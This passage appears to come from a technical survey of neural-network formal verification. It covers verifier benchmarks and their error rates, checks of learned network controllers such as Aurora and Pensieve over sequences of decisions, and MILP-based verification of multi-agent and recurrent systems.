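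*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) measures how verification time grows with the size of the input set. The tool checked whether a classifier with 50 hidden neurons, trained on census data, treats similar people similarly. With a narrow definition of "similar" (a radius of 0.01), it certified 86% of cases at 2.6 seconds each. Widening the radius to 0.10 reduced the share certified to 27% and raised the time to 99 seconds each. NNV3 also covers unusual networks, such as a classifier of four-frame videos, for which it proved 7 of 10 cases in about 36 seconds on average. For the largest networks, it provides a statistical guarantee based on sampling, which can miss rare inputs.

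Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two GPUs, which cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one very wide layer of 262,144 neurons. A more careful scheme left the bounds unchanged and saved 34–39% of memory on wide networks. Neither result helps much with branch and bound, where the weights take up little of the memory. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the adjustable slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes. The paper reports no running times, so it is unknown whether a second GPU also makes verification faster.

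These results are far from covering a frontier language model. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. The architecture is a bigger obstacle than the parameter count. Language models are transformers, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries unresolved on the transformers in the table, which have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it gave 10 wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it can't reveal whether a tool reports proofs too readily. NNV3 does not yet support transformers, or models that generate text one piece at a time.

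For the text classifiers in the table, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small classifier then reads. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model.

### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect for 8 of the 13 tools. An early prototype had the most incorrect answers, 955, which its author attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

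These figures probably understate the number of false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. To address this, one benchmark includes planted counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and its one wrong answer was on this benchmark. PyRAT, which came third overall, found 7.

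The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no answers marked incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A clean competition record is good evidence that a verifier is reliable, but few people would certify an aircraft based on that alone, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Rounding, which can make a proved property fail when the network runs, also complicates the scoring. Earlier competitions allowed for it by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property that another "refuted", and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise, since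 the program that checks the outputs also rounds.

A verification query can account for some rounding. NNV3 can prove a property for every network whose weights lie within a small range of the originals. Tumlin and colleagues allowed the weights in one layer of a digit classifier to vary by about as much as 8-bit storage would change them. NNV3 proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. This approach does not cover rounding in the calculations that use the weights.

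Another approach is to verify the verification tool itself. Davis and colleagues did this for the part of a tool called VERAPAK that splits the input region. They proved that the pieces always cover the original region without overlapping, and that the process ends. If a piece were missing, the tool could declare a property proved without having checked every input. But the proof covers a model of the algorithm that uses exact real numbers, while the tool is written in Python and rounds, so they used automated testing to compare the two. They also had to assume that the programs VERAPAK calls to check each piece are correct.

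Checkable proofs avoid much of this, because they remove the need to trust the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists needs more support, so some tools write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the example with x, the proof would be a tree that splits at 0.5 into two branches. The checker would confirm that the branches cover every x from 0 to 1 and that the arithmetic on each gives at most 1.

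Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that a verifier's proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that tools have to switch off some of their optimisations while recording it. They propose merging similar neurons into a smaller network, proving the property there, and then proving that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. They had not yet tested how much this saves. VNN-COMP does not require tools to produce proofs, and its organisers describe this as a longer-term goal.

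## How is one learned node verified inside a conventional computer network?

In most computer networks that use a learned controller, everything else is conventional software, so a proof has to cover only one neural network and whatever the conventional software might do. Engineers can describe that software by a few limits on its behaviour, which is much easier than modelling its code, but the guarantee then holds only if the software stays within those limits. Because the controller acts repeatedly, the verifier has to handle sequences of decisions as well as single ones.

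### Replacing the rest of the system with limits

Suppose only one of the two senders is learned and the other is conventional. The learned sender still sets its rate to ReLU(10 − m), where m is the rate the conventional sender has announced. Before its next announcement, the conventional sender may slow down, stay at m, or speed up by at most 1, but it never sends faster than 10. A nondeterministic model of this sender needs only one rule: the new rate c can be anything from 0 to min(m + 1, 10).

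The learned sender's rate is 10 − m, so the total is 10 − m + c, which is at most 11. The proof holds for any program that obeys the rule, however it works internally. But if the conventional sender can actually raise its rate by 3, the total can reach 13, and analyzing the neural network would not reveal the mistake.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021) applied this approach to three controllers from the research literature. The user of its tool, whiRL, supplies a relation T(s, s′), which is true if state s′ can follow state s. If the exact relation is too complicated, the user supplies an over-approximation, which also allows some steps that can never happen. A safety proof still holds for the real system, but a counterexample may be spurious.

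One of the three controllers is Aurora, which adjusts a sender's rate to avoid congestion. Its input is a sliding window of 30 numbers, with three measurements for each of the last ten rate changes. The measurements are the delay relative to the lowest delay so far, the trend in the delay, and the ratio of packets sent to packets received. At each step, three new numbers replace the three oldest. The model requires the other 27 to carry over unchanged but puts few constraints on the new ones, since they depend on traffic and equipment that Aurora cannot observe.

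### Checking k decisions at once

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within the first k states of a run:

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

Here I is true of starting states, B is true of states that violate the requirement, and ∨ means "or". To turn this formula into a verification query, whiRL makes k copies of the neural network, one per decision, and treats them as a single larger network. T becomes constraints that link each copy's output to the next copy's input. An ordinary verifier for single networks can then do the search.

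For example, we might require the learned sender to keep its rate at 4 or above. The conventional sender starts by announcing 4. With k = 3, the query contains three announced rates, each at most 1 above the one before, and three copies of ReLU(10 − m). The lowest possible outputs are 6, 5 and 4, so the verifier finds no violation. With k = 4, it finds one, because the conventional sender can announce 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the learned sender's rate then drops to 3.

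Verification slows quickly as k increases, because the worst-case work for n neurons and k decisions grows as 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora's sliding window helps, because five successive inputs contain only 42 different numbers instead of 150. Even so, for one requirement on Aurora, whose network has just 48 neurons, whiRL took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6 and hours for 7 and 8. At k = 9, it had returned no answer after 24 hours.

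For liveness properties, the usual method is to look for a loop, a run that returns to an earlier state without anything good having happened in between, and so could repeat forever. This can miss violations when the states are continuous, as Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we require that the total keeps returning to 10 or less. The conventional sender could raise its rate from 4 to 5, then to 5.5, 5.75 and so on, halving the increase each time. The total would be 11, 10.5, 10.25 and so on, so it would stay above 10 without any state repeating.

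### Runs of any length

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended whiRL with k-induction, which can prove a property for runs of unlimited length.

The proof of a safety property has two parts. Bounded model checking first shows that no violation occurs in the first k states. The verifier then searches for k safe states followed by a violation, starting from any state, even one that the system may never reach. If no such sequence exists, there can never be a first violation, so the property always holds. If one exists, the result is inconclusive, and the verifier tries again with a larger k. For the total of 11, k = 1 is enough, because the total is at most 11 after any announcement.

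For a liveness property, the verifier searches for k states in a row in which nothing good happens, again from any starting point. If it finds none, every k successive states include a good one, so the proof also limits how long the system can go without reaching a good state.

This method also fails on the shrinking increases, which can keep the total above 10 for any number of rounds. It works if the conventional sender must also hold or reduce its rate for one round after each raise. With k = 1, the verifier finds a single overloaded round, which is inconclusive. With k = 2, it finds no two overloaded rounds in a row, because that would require two successive raises. The total is therefore at most 10 in at least one of every two consecutive rounds, forever. Only the assumption about the conventional sender has changed, not the neural network.

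The extended tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between searching for a counterexample with bounded model checking and attempting a proof by k-induction, and increases k if neither succeeds. It may still run out of time.

### Results on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

Besides Aurora, the two studies covered Pensieve, the video controller from the first section, and DeepRM, which chooses which waiting job a computing cluster starts next. For Aurora, "excellent conditions" means no packet loss and delays within 1% of the minimum, and "heavy loss" means at least half the packets are lost while delays stay low.

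| System | Requirement | Bounded search (whiRL) | Later result (whiRL 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually changes its rate | No violation up to k = 10 | |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raises its rate | Violation at k = 2, in seconds | Proved with k = 2, in seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lowers its rate at once | Violation at k = 1, in seconds | |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lowers its rate | No violation up to k = 8, in hours | Proved with k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
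| Pensieve | Fast downloads: leaves the lowest bitrate | Violations for every k from 2 to 8 | |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: eventually picks the lowest bitrate | No violation up to k = 8, in about an hour | Narrower version proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Half the cluster free, five small jobs waiting: starts one | Proved, in seconds | Proved for any level of use, in seconds |
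| DeepRM | Whole cluster free, one large job waiting: starts it | Violation at k = 1, in seconds | |
| DeepRM | Nothing free, five identical jobs waiting: waits | Violation at k = 1, in seconds | Proved that it never waits |

The two results on heavy loss are consistent. Aurora sometimes fails to slow down when it should, but never five times in a row.

The results on Aurora's behavior in excellent conditions conflict. Eliyahu and colleagues found a run in which Aurora kept cutting its rate to the minimum and then stayed there. Amir and colleagues then proved that Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two decisions. The two results cannot both be true of the same network with the same limits, and neither paper explains the difference. One possible cause is retraining. Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, and found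 that the copies reacted differently to conditions outside the training data, so a proof about one copy may not apply to another.

The later proof for Pensieve is weaker than the original requirement. It shows only that the controller does not choose the highest of the six bitrates. It also assumes that the last eight video segments all took equally long to download, and it covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

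A proved property can mislead. DeepRM provably starts a small job when half the cluster is free, which is correct. But Amir and colleagues also proved that whenever five identical jobs are queued, DeepRM prefers starting the second one to waiting, however busy the cluster is. It satisfies the first property only because it ignores whether the cluster has room.

All of these results are for modified controllers. Aurora originally used tanh, a smooth function, and Isac and colleagues showed that a complete verification method may not exist for such functions. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. Pensieve and DeepRM originally sampled their actions from a probability distribution, but the modified versions always take the most probable action. Some of the real systems also have hand-written rules that override the network in extreme situations, so a violation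 in the table may not occur in practice.

Earlier tests had suggested that Pensieve rarely picks 1,200 kilobits per second. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska proved that if the last four speed measurements were all exactly 1,200, this bitrate is never the most probable choice, whatever the other inputs are. The original Pensieve still picks it occasionally because its choice is random, but a version that always takes the most probable option never would under those conditions.

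The method checks one decision at a time, usually in under 20 seconds. It restricts inputs such as the previous bitrate to values that can actually occur. In the two situations studied, the sizes of the next video segment's versions did not affect Pensieve's choice. It would have made the same choice even if the 750-kilobit version had been as large as the 4,300-kilobit one.

### Checking wider ranges of inputs

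Zangooei and colleagues check requirements over large ranges of inputs, instead of around a few situations that an expert picks. Their tool, diffRL, compares two copies of one controller that receive slightly different inputs. For Pensieve, one copy might receive a measured speed that is higher by up to 1% of the range, and it should not respond with a much lower bitrate than the other. The tool checks each forbidden pair of choices separately, so each query specifies which outputs the verifier must compare. Pensieve needs only six such queries, but they forbid only drops of three or more bitrate levels, so a controller that drops two levels when the connection improves still passes.

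The results depend heavily on how much of the input range the query covers. For a nine-input version of Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three requirements over 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, one verifier found violations of all three requirements, and the other two ran out of time. The proofs cover only about 4% of the possible input combinations, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. If the tool trims both ends of each range, as it does for Pensieve, it also excludes the excellent conditions in the table, since zero loss and minimum delay are at the ends.

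The same study examined CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 made CMARS allocate 29 blocks of capacity instead of 3. Random testing would be unlikely to find such a case.

Smaller networks are easier to verify, sometimes with little loss of performance. Halving the width of Pensieve's layers cut unresolved queries by about 45%, and the controller still earned nearly the same reward in training. This is probably the most useful finding for an engineer who can still choose the network's size.

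### Training a controller to be provable

When a proof fails, training the controller for longer does not reliably help. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven rounds of training. The requirements that the final version met already held after the first round, and the others never held. Zangooei and colleagues proved some properties of Pensieve at one stage of training and found them false at a later one.

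Yang and colleagues instead put a verifier inside the training process. Their system, C3 (later renamed Canopy), builds on Orca, which multiplies the congestion window suggested by a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, by a factor between ¼ and 4. One rule is that the window should not grow when delays are long. At each training step, the verifier uses interval bounds to find the range of changes the controller could make to the window. If this range runs from −6 to +2, three quarters of it obeys the rule, and the controller scores 0.75. A pass or fail would give training much less to learn from, because early versions fail almost every time. In the best-performing version, this score made up a quarter of the reward.

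In tests on 22 recorded or artificial patterns of link capacity, the verifier could fully certify 50–71% of C3's decisions against the delay rules, 1.8 to 6.5 times as many as for Orca. On links with large buffers, C3's 95th-percentile delay was 29–78% shorter than Orca's. The main drawback was 7.5% lower link use when capacity varied a lot and buffers were large. Training also ran at about a fifth of its normal speed.

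This makes a proof more likely to succeed, but it doesn't prove the whole controller correct. At least 29% of decisions had no full certificate. Each certificate also covers only a range of delays, with all other measurements fixed at the values observed at that moment. C3 cannot certify requirements over time, such as "the rate eventually recovers", because it has no model of how the network responds to the controller's actions.

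### When the other senders are learned too

Real links carry traffic from many senders, and several of them may use learned controllers. Suppose we replace the conventional sender in our example with a second copy of the learned one. The proof that the total is at most 11 no longer applies, because a learned sender can raise its rate by more than 1, as in the jump from 4 to 6 in the first section.

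We could weaken the assumption and let the other sender move to any rate from 0 to 10. The proof would then cover a learned competitor. But the competitor could announce 0 and then send at 10, so the best bound would be 20, which is useless for a link that carries 10.

The proofs about Aurora's decisions would still hold if a competing sender were also learned, because their model already allows almost any measurements. But they cover only how one sender responds to what it measures. Two Aurora senders could meet every Aurora requirement in the table while one of them takes nearly the whole link, or while both speed up and slow down together forever. Ruling out these outcomes would require a query that contains both neural networks and a model of how their combined traffic causes the delays and losses that each one measures. None of these studies includes such a query.

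## How are several networks verified together?

To prove a property of several learned nodes together, a solver needs one query that contains all their networks and a model of how their combined actions change what each node observes next. Researchers have built such queries for small systems. A solver can, in principle, always answer questions about a fixed number of steps. No algorithm can answer every question about runs of unlimited length, but some methods can answer a useful share of them.

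### The joint model

Hosseini and colleagues express the loop of observations and actions from the first section in three equations, for a fixed number of learned nodes. Write w for the environment's state, and oᵢ, aᵢ and hᵢ for what node i observes, does and remembers. Each step t then works like this:

oᵢ(t) = observeᵢ(w(t))

(aᵢ(t), hᵢ(t+1)) = networkᵢ(oᵢ(t), hᵢ(t))

w(t+1) ∈ τ(w(t), a₁(t), …, aₛ(t))

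Each node's network, also called its policy, computes the node's action at each step. A feed-forward network uses only the current observation, while a recurrent network also uses a memory, which is some numbers that it updates and carries over to the next step. After the nodes act, the environment can move to any state in the set τ of possible next states, and a proof must cover them all.

For the two senders, w is the pair of rates (x, y). Each sender observes the other's rate, and its action is the rate it wants to use. Every node acts at every step in this model, so τ has to specify which senders can update. If only one sender may update at a time, τ contains (a₁, y) and (x, a₂). If they may also update together, τ also contains (a₁, a₂). To allow late messages, w must also record the last rate each sender received, and τ must not fix when a new rate arrives.

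The joint state consists of w and all the memories. Without the memories, different situations would look the same. Suppose each sender remembers the rate it received one step earlier and, to be cautious, subtracts the larger of the old and new rates from 10. Both start at 4 with a remembered 4, and they always update together. The rates go from (4,4) to (6,6) and back to (4,4). The senders now remember a 6 instead of a 4, so the rates stay at (4,4) for another step instead of going to (6,6). The joint state repeats only after three steps.

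Every part of the model has to be piecewise linear, so that linear constraints can describe it exactly. ReLU networks meet this condition. The physics of an aircraft or a swinging pole usually doesn't, so engineers approximate it with linear pieces, and the proof then covers the approximation.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

Much of this work comes from a group at Imperial College London, which began by verifying systems with a single learned node. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) verified VerticalCAS, which helps a pilot avoid another aircraft by advising them once a second to climb, descend or carry on. It has nine small networks, but only one is active at a time, and the previous advisory determines which. The other aircraft flies straight and level. The nondeterminism comes from the pilot, who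 may respond to an advisory with any of three accelerations.

The specification uses a bounded version of CTL, in which every formula covers only a fixed number of steps. AXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps in every future, and EXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps in at least one. The property checked was AXᵏ(|h| > 100), where h is the vertical distance between the aircraft in feet. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it.

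If the aircraft descends at 19.5 feet per second, the property holds at every step tested. At 22.5 feet per second, the solver finds a counterexample at k = 3. VerticalCAS advises a climb each time, but the pilot chooses the gentlest response, an upward acceleration of about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft loses 67.5 − 36.2 = 31.3 feet in three seconds, which leaves a gap of 97.7 feet. By then it has stopped descending, and 22 seconds remain before the two aircraft would meet horizontally. The specification is stricter than the real goal, because a near collision requires the aircraft to be close both vertically and horizontally.

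The pilot's choices can be encoded in one large mixed-integer linear program (MILP), with extra binary variables that select one choice at each step, or in a separate, smaller program for each sequence of choices. Six steps require 3⁶ = 729 of these smaller programs, but several solvers can work on them in parallel. In the 2020 tests of the 19.5 case, the large program hit its two-hour limit at four steps, while eight parallel solvers finished six steps in 797 seconds.

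A longer journal version by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), under the same title, reversed this result. Its method first computes bounds on each variable at each step and gives them to the solver. With these bounds, the large program took 0.18 seconds for six steps and 0.48 seconds for ten, while the separate programs took 170 seconds for ten. The newer solver and processor probably helped, but they are unlikely to explain a change of this size. Some cases remained hard, and at a descent rate of 43.5 feet per second, no version of the method settled the tenth step within an hour.

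The journal version also tested an agent that crosses a three-by-three grid of ice with holes in two of its tiles. The agent may slip to either side of the direction it chose. The separate programs took 10 seconds to verify eight steps, while the large program took 3,476 seconds. An agent that heads down from the middle tile can end up on any of three tiles. The large program has to use one set of bounds that covers all three, and those bounds also allow impossible states, such as being on several tiles at once.

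The separate programs proved that this agent avoids the holes for ten steps, which is enough to prove that it always will. The agent has no memory and the grid has only nine tiles, so any tile it can ever reach is reachable within eight moves. The same argument fails for flight because positions in the air vary continuously, so ten safe seconds don't guarantee that the eleventh will be safe.

### What an algorithm can and cannot settle

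Hosseini and colleagues extended this approach to several nodes, with or without memory, and to all of LTL. They proved that verification is decidable for bounded LTL formulas, which refer only to a fixed number of steps. This is because a fixed number of steps requires a finite number of linear constraints and binary variables, and a MILP solver can always determine whether such a set has a solution. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time can grow exponentially.

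The verification problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, even for one node without memory in an environment with no uncertainty. Akintunde and colleagues proved this by making such a system simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Two decimals can store the tape, one with the symbols to the left of the machine's current position as its digits and the other with those to the right. If the right-hand number is 0.12, a move to the right reads off the 1 and leaves 0.12 × 10 − 1 = 0.2. The system eventually reaches a certain state if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

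Hosseini and colleagues state the same result for LTL and systems of several nodes. The proof by Akintunde and colleagues needs numbers with unlimited digits, which no real controller has. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, the system has finitely many states, but far too many to search one by one.

Verifying bounded CTL properties is decidable but can take a great deal of computation. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also proved that it is in coNEXPTIME, so if a property is false, there is evidence of this that a computer can check in exponential time.

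The high complexity comes from properties about what remains possible. One bad run is enough to refute "the total never exceeds 10 in the first ten steps". But a counterexample to "some schedule brings the total to exactly 10 after ten steps" has to show that every schedule fails, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs if there are three possible updates at each step. Plain safety over a fixed number of steps is only coNP-complete, the same class as proving a property of a single network. The later discussion of competing nodes covers the group's similar results for ATL, which is about what some of the nodes can enforce.

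### From bounds to an exact answer

Hosseini and colleagues' method starts with bound propagation, the technique that needs the least computation. It takes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the joint state, including the memories, and uses them to compute limits for the next step. It repeats this for every step the property covers.

Suppose two senders each start at a rate between 3 and 5, and only one updates at a time. If the first sender updates, its new rate is 10 minus the second sender's rate, so it lies between 5 and 7. The second sender's rate is still between 3 and 5. These limits allow a total of up to 12, so the method can't prove that the total stays within 10. The actual total is exactly 10, but the limits don't record how the first rate depends on the second.

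With memory, such errors can build up. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a recurrent network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and an output z that starts at 0 and is also its memory:

z(t) = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z(t−1))

Interval bounds give z ≤ 1 after one step, z ≤ 2 after two and z ≤ 3 after three, but z is always 0 because x₂ − x₁ is never more than x₁ + x₂.

If the bounds are too loose, the method builds a MILP recursively. It creates variables for the starting state, then variables for the state after one step with constraints that link them to the start, and so on. For the senders, the constraints for one step are:

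If s = 1: x′ = ReLU(10 − y) and y′ = y

If s = 0: x′ = x and y′ = ReLU(10 − x)

The binary variable s represents the schedule, and each ReLU needs its own binary variable, as in the encoding of a single network. The solver maximizes the total after each step. The maximum is 10, which proves the property for that number of steps. If the senders may also update together, the maximum is 14, reached from a start at (3,3), and the values of the variables give the counterexample.

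The solver can still use the earlier bounds to identify neurons it doesn't need to split on. The rates x and y never exceed 10, so 10 − x and 10 − y are never negative and their ReLUs have no effect. This removes two of the three binary variables per step, leaving only the one for the schedule. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

They measured the gain on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land in unpredictable wind. The system has one learned node, with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The property to verify is that the craft tilts by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps. The table compares their method with the recursive MILP alone and with the approach of *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019), which first converts the recurrent network into an equivalent feed-forward one. Times are in seconds, with a limit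 of 10,000.

| Steps | Conversion to feed-forward (2019) | Recursive MILP alone | With bounds and splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | no answer | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | no answer | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At five steps, most of the speed-up comes from the recursive encoding, which is about 110 times as fast as the conversion. The bounds settle the first three steps almost instantly but help less after that. Hosseini and colleagues say bounds and splitting give about a tenfold speed-up at larger step counts, but their figures show about a fourfold speed-up at ten steps.

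### Runs that repeat

Checking a finite number of steps can refute an "always" property, and can prove an "eventually" property if every run reaches the goal within those steps. Refuting "eventually" requires showing that some run never reaches the goal. One way to do this is the loop search from the previous section. A run that leads into such a loop is called a lasso.

For example, if the original senders always update together, they return to (4,4) after two steps. Because they have no memory, the joint state is then the same as at the start, so the loop can repeat forever. The total reaches 12 in each loop, which refutes F G(x + y ≤ 10), "eventually always within capacity".

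A lasso search needs the exact encoding, because an over-approximation may contain loops that the real system doesn't have. It also has to compare states from two moments of the same run. The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper considers only runs that have not reached the goal, and checks whether the set of states possible after t steps overlaps the set possible after some earlier number of steps. A state in both sets could come from two different runs.

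That check can go wrong when the starting state is uncertain. Suppose the senders that move only halfway towards the free capacity each start anywhere from 4 to 5, and exactly one updates at each step. From (4,4), the first sender can move to 5, giving (5,4), which is also a possible starting state. The set of states reachable in one step therefore overlaps the set of starting states. But no run ever repeats a state, because the gap between the total and 10 halves at every step. The printed algorithm would wrongly report that the total may never reach 9.9.

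The repair is easy because the MILP already has variables for every step of a run, so it can require the state at one step to equal the state at an earlier step of that run. The actual program may well do this. Whether it does matters for the paper's pendulum test, where the method searched up to 20 steps for runs that never swing the pendulum upright. The pendulum's starting position was uncertain, so anyone relying on a reported loop should replay it first.

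A lasso search also misses runs that never repeat exactly, like the one in the previous section, so finding no counterexample does not prove the property.

### Invariants

To prove that the system is safe however long it runs, the method searches for an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can't leave by taking a step from any state in it. If every state in the set is safe, the system always stays safe.

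When the original senders update one at a time, the condition "both rates are between 0 and 10 and their total is at most 10" is an invariant. The starting state (4,4) satisfies it. If the first sender updates, its new rate is 10 − y, which is between 0 and 10, and the total becomes 10. The same holds for the second sender. The link is therefore never overloaded, provided messages are fresh. If both senders may update together, the condition is no longer an invariant, because (4,4) can lead to (6,6).

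Checking this invariant took a single step, with one copy of each network, although the result covers runs of unlimited length. The difficult part is to find an invariant in the first place. Hosseini and colleagues use two automatic searches:

- Start from the initial states and keep adding the states that the system can reach next. If a step adds nothing new, the collected set is the smallest invariant. From (4,4), the first step adds (6,4) and (4,6), and the next adds nothing.
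- Start from all conceivable states and compute where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. If every state that remains is safe, and the real system was safe up to then, it is safe forever. For these senders one step is enough, because the total is exactly 10 after any update.

Both searches can run forever even when a simple invariant exists, as the halfway senders show. From (4,4), their total goes from 8 to 9, 9.5, 9.75 and so on, so each step adds new states. From (10,10), the total goes from 20 to 15, 12.5, 11.25 and so on, so some unsafe states always remain. The invariant from the previous example still works, because an update moves the total halfway to 10 and never past it. A person who notices this can give that invariant to a solver, which only has to check one step.

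The three techniques complement each other:

| Technique | "Always φ" | "Eventually φ" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso | no use | can refute |
| Invariant | can prove | can refute |

An invariant refutes "eventually φ" by showing that φ is false in every state the system can reach. This technique works on some systems and returns "unknown" on others.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant searches on Cart Pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The controller had to keep the pole within a given angle and the cart close to the centre at all times. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the method proved this for all four angles tested, in 5 to 12 seconds each. The method took under 3 seconds to show that a controller with a single layer of 16 units failed at every angle.

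For the third controller, which has one layer of 32 units, the method proved the strictest limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the looser limits of 6 and 18 degrees. The 4.5-degree proof also covers the looser limits, since a pole that never tilts by more than 4.5 degrees never tilts by more than 6 or 18. Running times evidently depend on much more than how hard the property is for the controller to meet, so it is worth trying a stricter property when a looser one times out.

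These proofs are for a piecewise-linear approximation of the pole's physics. Small differences between the approximation and the real pole could add up over an unlimited run, so the guarantee applies to the real pole only if τ is wide enough to include the approximation error.

### Four agents

Simple Spread was the only test with more than one learned node. Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and the pendulum each have one. In Simple Spread, a group of agents has to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues used groups of two and four. Each agent had its own recurrent network, with two layers of 8 units, and could start anywhere in a square.

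They checked two formulas, where "there" means that the first agent is at a landmark:

- Recurrence, G≤t F≤t(there): at each of the next t steps, the agent will be at a landmark again within a further t steps.
- Stability, F≤t G≤t(there): within t steps, the agent reaches a landmark and then stays at one for t steps.

The running time grew almost exponentially as t rose to 9. The paper also reports that stability holds and recurrence fails, which is impossible because an agent that reaches a landmark and stays there also satisfies recurrence. The labels may be swapped, since the text introduces the two formulas in the reverse of their printed order.

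The growth in running time is easy to explain. Each agent has 16 ReLU units, and each unit needs a binary variable at every step:

4 agents × 16 units × 9 steps = 576 binary variables

In the worst case, a solver has to consider 2⁵⁷⁶ combinations. Each further step adds 64 variables for four agents and 32 for two. With t = 9, the nested formulas refer to states up to 18 steps ahead, which raises the number of variables to 1,152. Bounds can fix some of these variables in advance, but they become looser with every step, so they help least with the largest programs.

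Even a clear result would have verified little of the group's task. Both formulas concern only the first agent, and neither requires the group to avoid collisions or to cover every landmark. Those requirements would be easy to add, since they are linear conditions on the agents' positions. Message delays would take more work. In Simple Spread, every agent observes the exact positions of all the others at every step, so information is never out of date and the fault that overloaded the two senders' link could not occur.

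*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) calls direct verification of the networks intractable and instead replaces each one with a decision tree trained to imitate it. Standard model checkers can handle the trees, but the resulting proof applies to the trees, not the networks. With the agents' 14 raw measurements as input, the trees matched the networks' decisions only 78.2% of the time. If errors were independent, a tree would match its network for nine decisions in a row only 11% of the time. The researchers therefore designed 50 more informative inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours. These should bring the trees closer to the networks, but the proof doesn't cover any decisions on which they still differ.

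Direct verification does not yet appear to have overcome its limits. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists recurrent networks, multiple agents and long runs among the open challenges, and a team of agents can combine all three. The size of an invariant check does not depend on the length of the run. For four Simple Spread agents, checking a proposed invariant would need 64 binary variables for the networks. But somebody has to find an invariant that works for all four agents at once, and the check still has to include every network.

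## Can the nodes be verified separately?

The nodes can be verified separately by writing down what each node must do, checking each node against its own specification, and then proving that the specifications together imply the requirement for the whole system. Researchers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It replaces one large query containing every network with several smaller ones, but someone has to find specifications that the networks satisfy and that are strong enough to prove the system requirement.

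### Dividing the proof

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a node's inputs and G is a guarantee about its outputs. The node satisfies the contract if G holds in every run in which A holds, regardless of what happens in other runs.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed this approach for systems that contain neural networks. The simplest rule divides a system into two parts, M₁ and M₂:

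If M₁ satisfies A → P, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P.

Each condition concerns only one part, so no query has to contain both.

The original two senders have no useful contract of this kind, because separate guarantees only limit their total to 20. Suppose we change each sender's network to ReLU(5 − m/2), where m is still the rate it receives. The contract assumes only that m is not negative, and guarantees a rate between 0 and 5. A verifier can check this with one interval calculation. The assumption always holds, because m is a rate that the other sender used at some point, and ReLU never outputs a negative number. Both senders start at 4, so the total never exceeds 10. The proof makes no assumption about when the senders update or how old m is, so it covers every schedule and delay.

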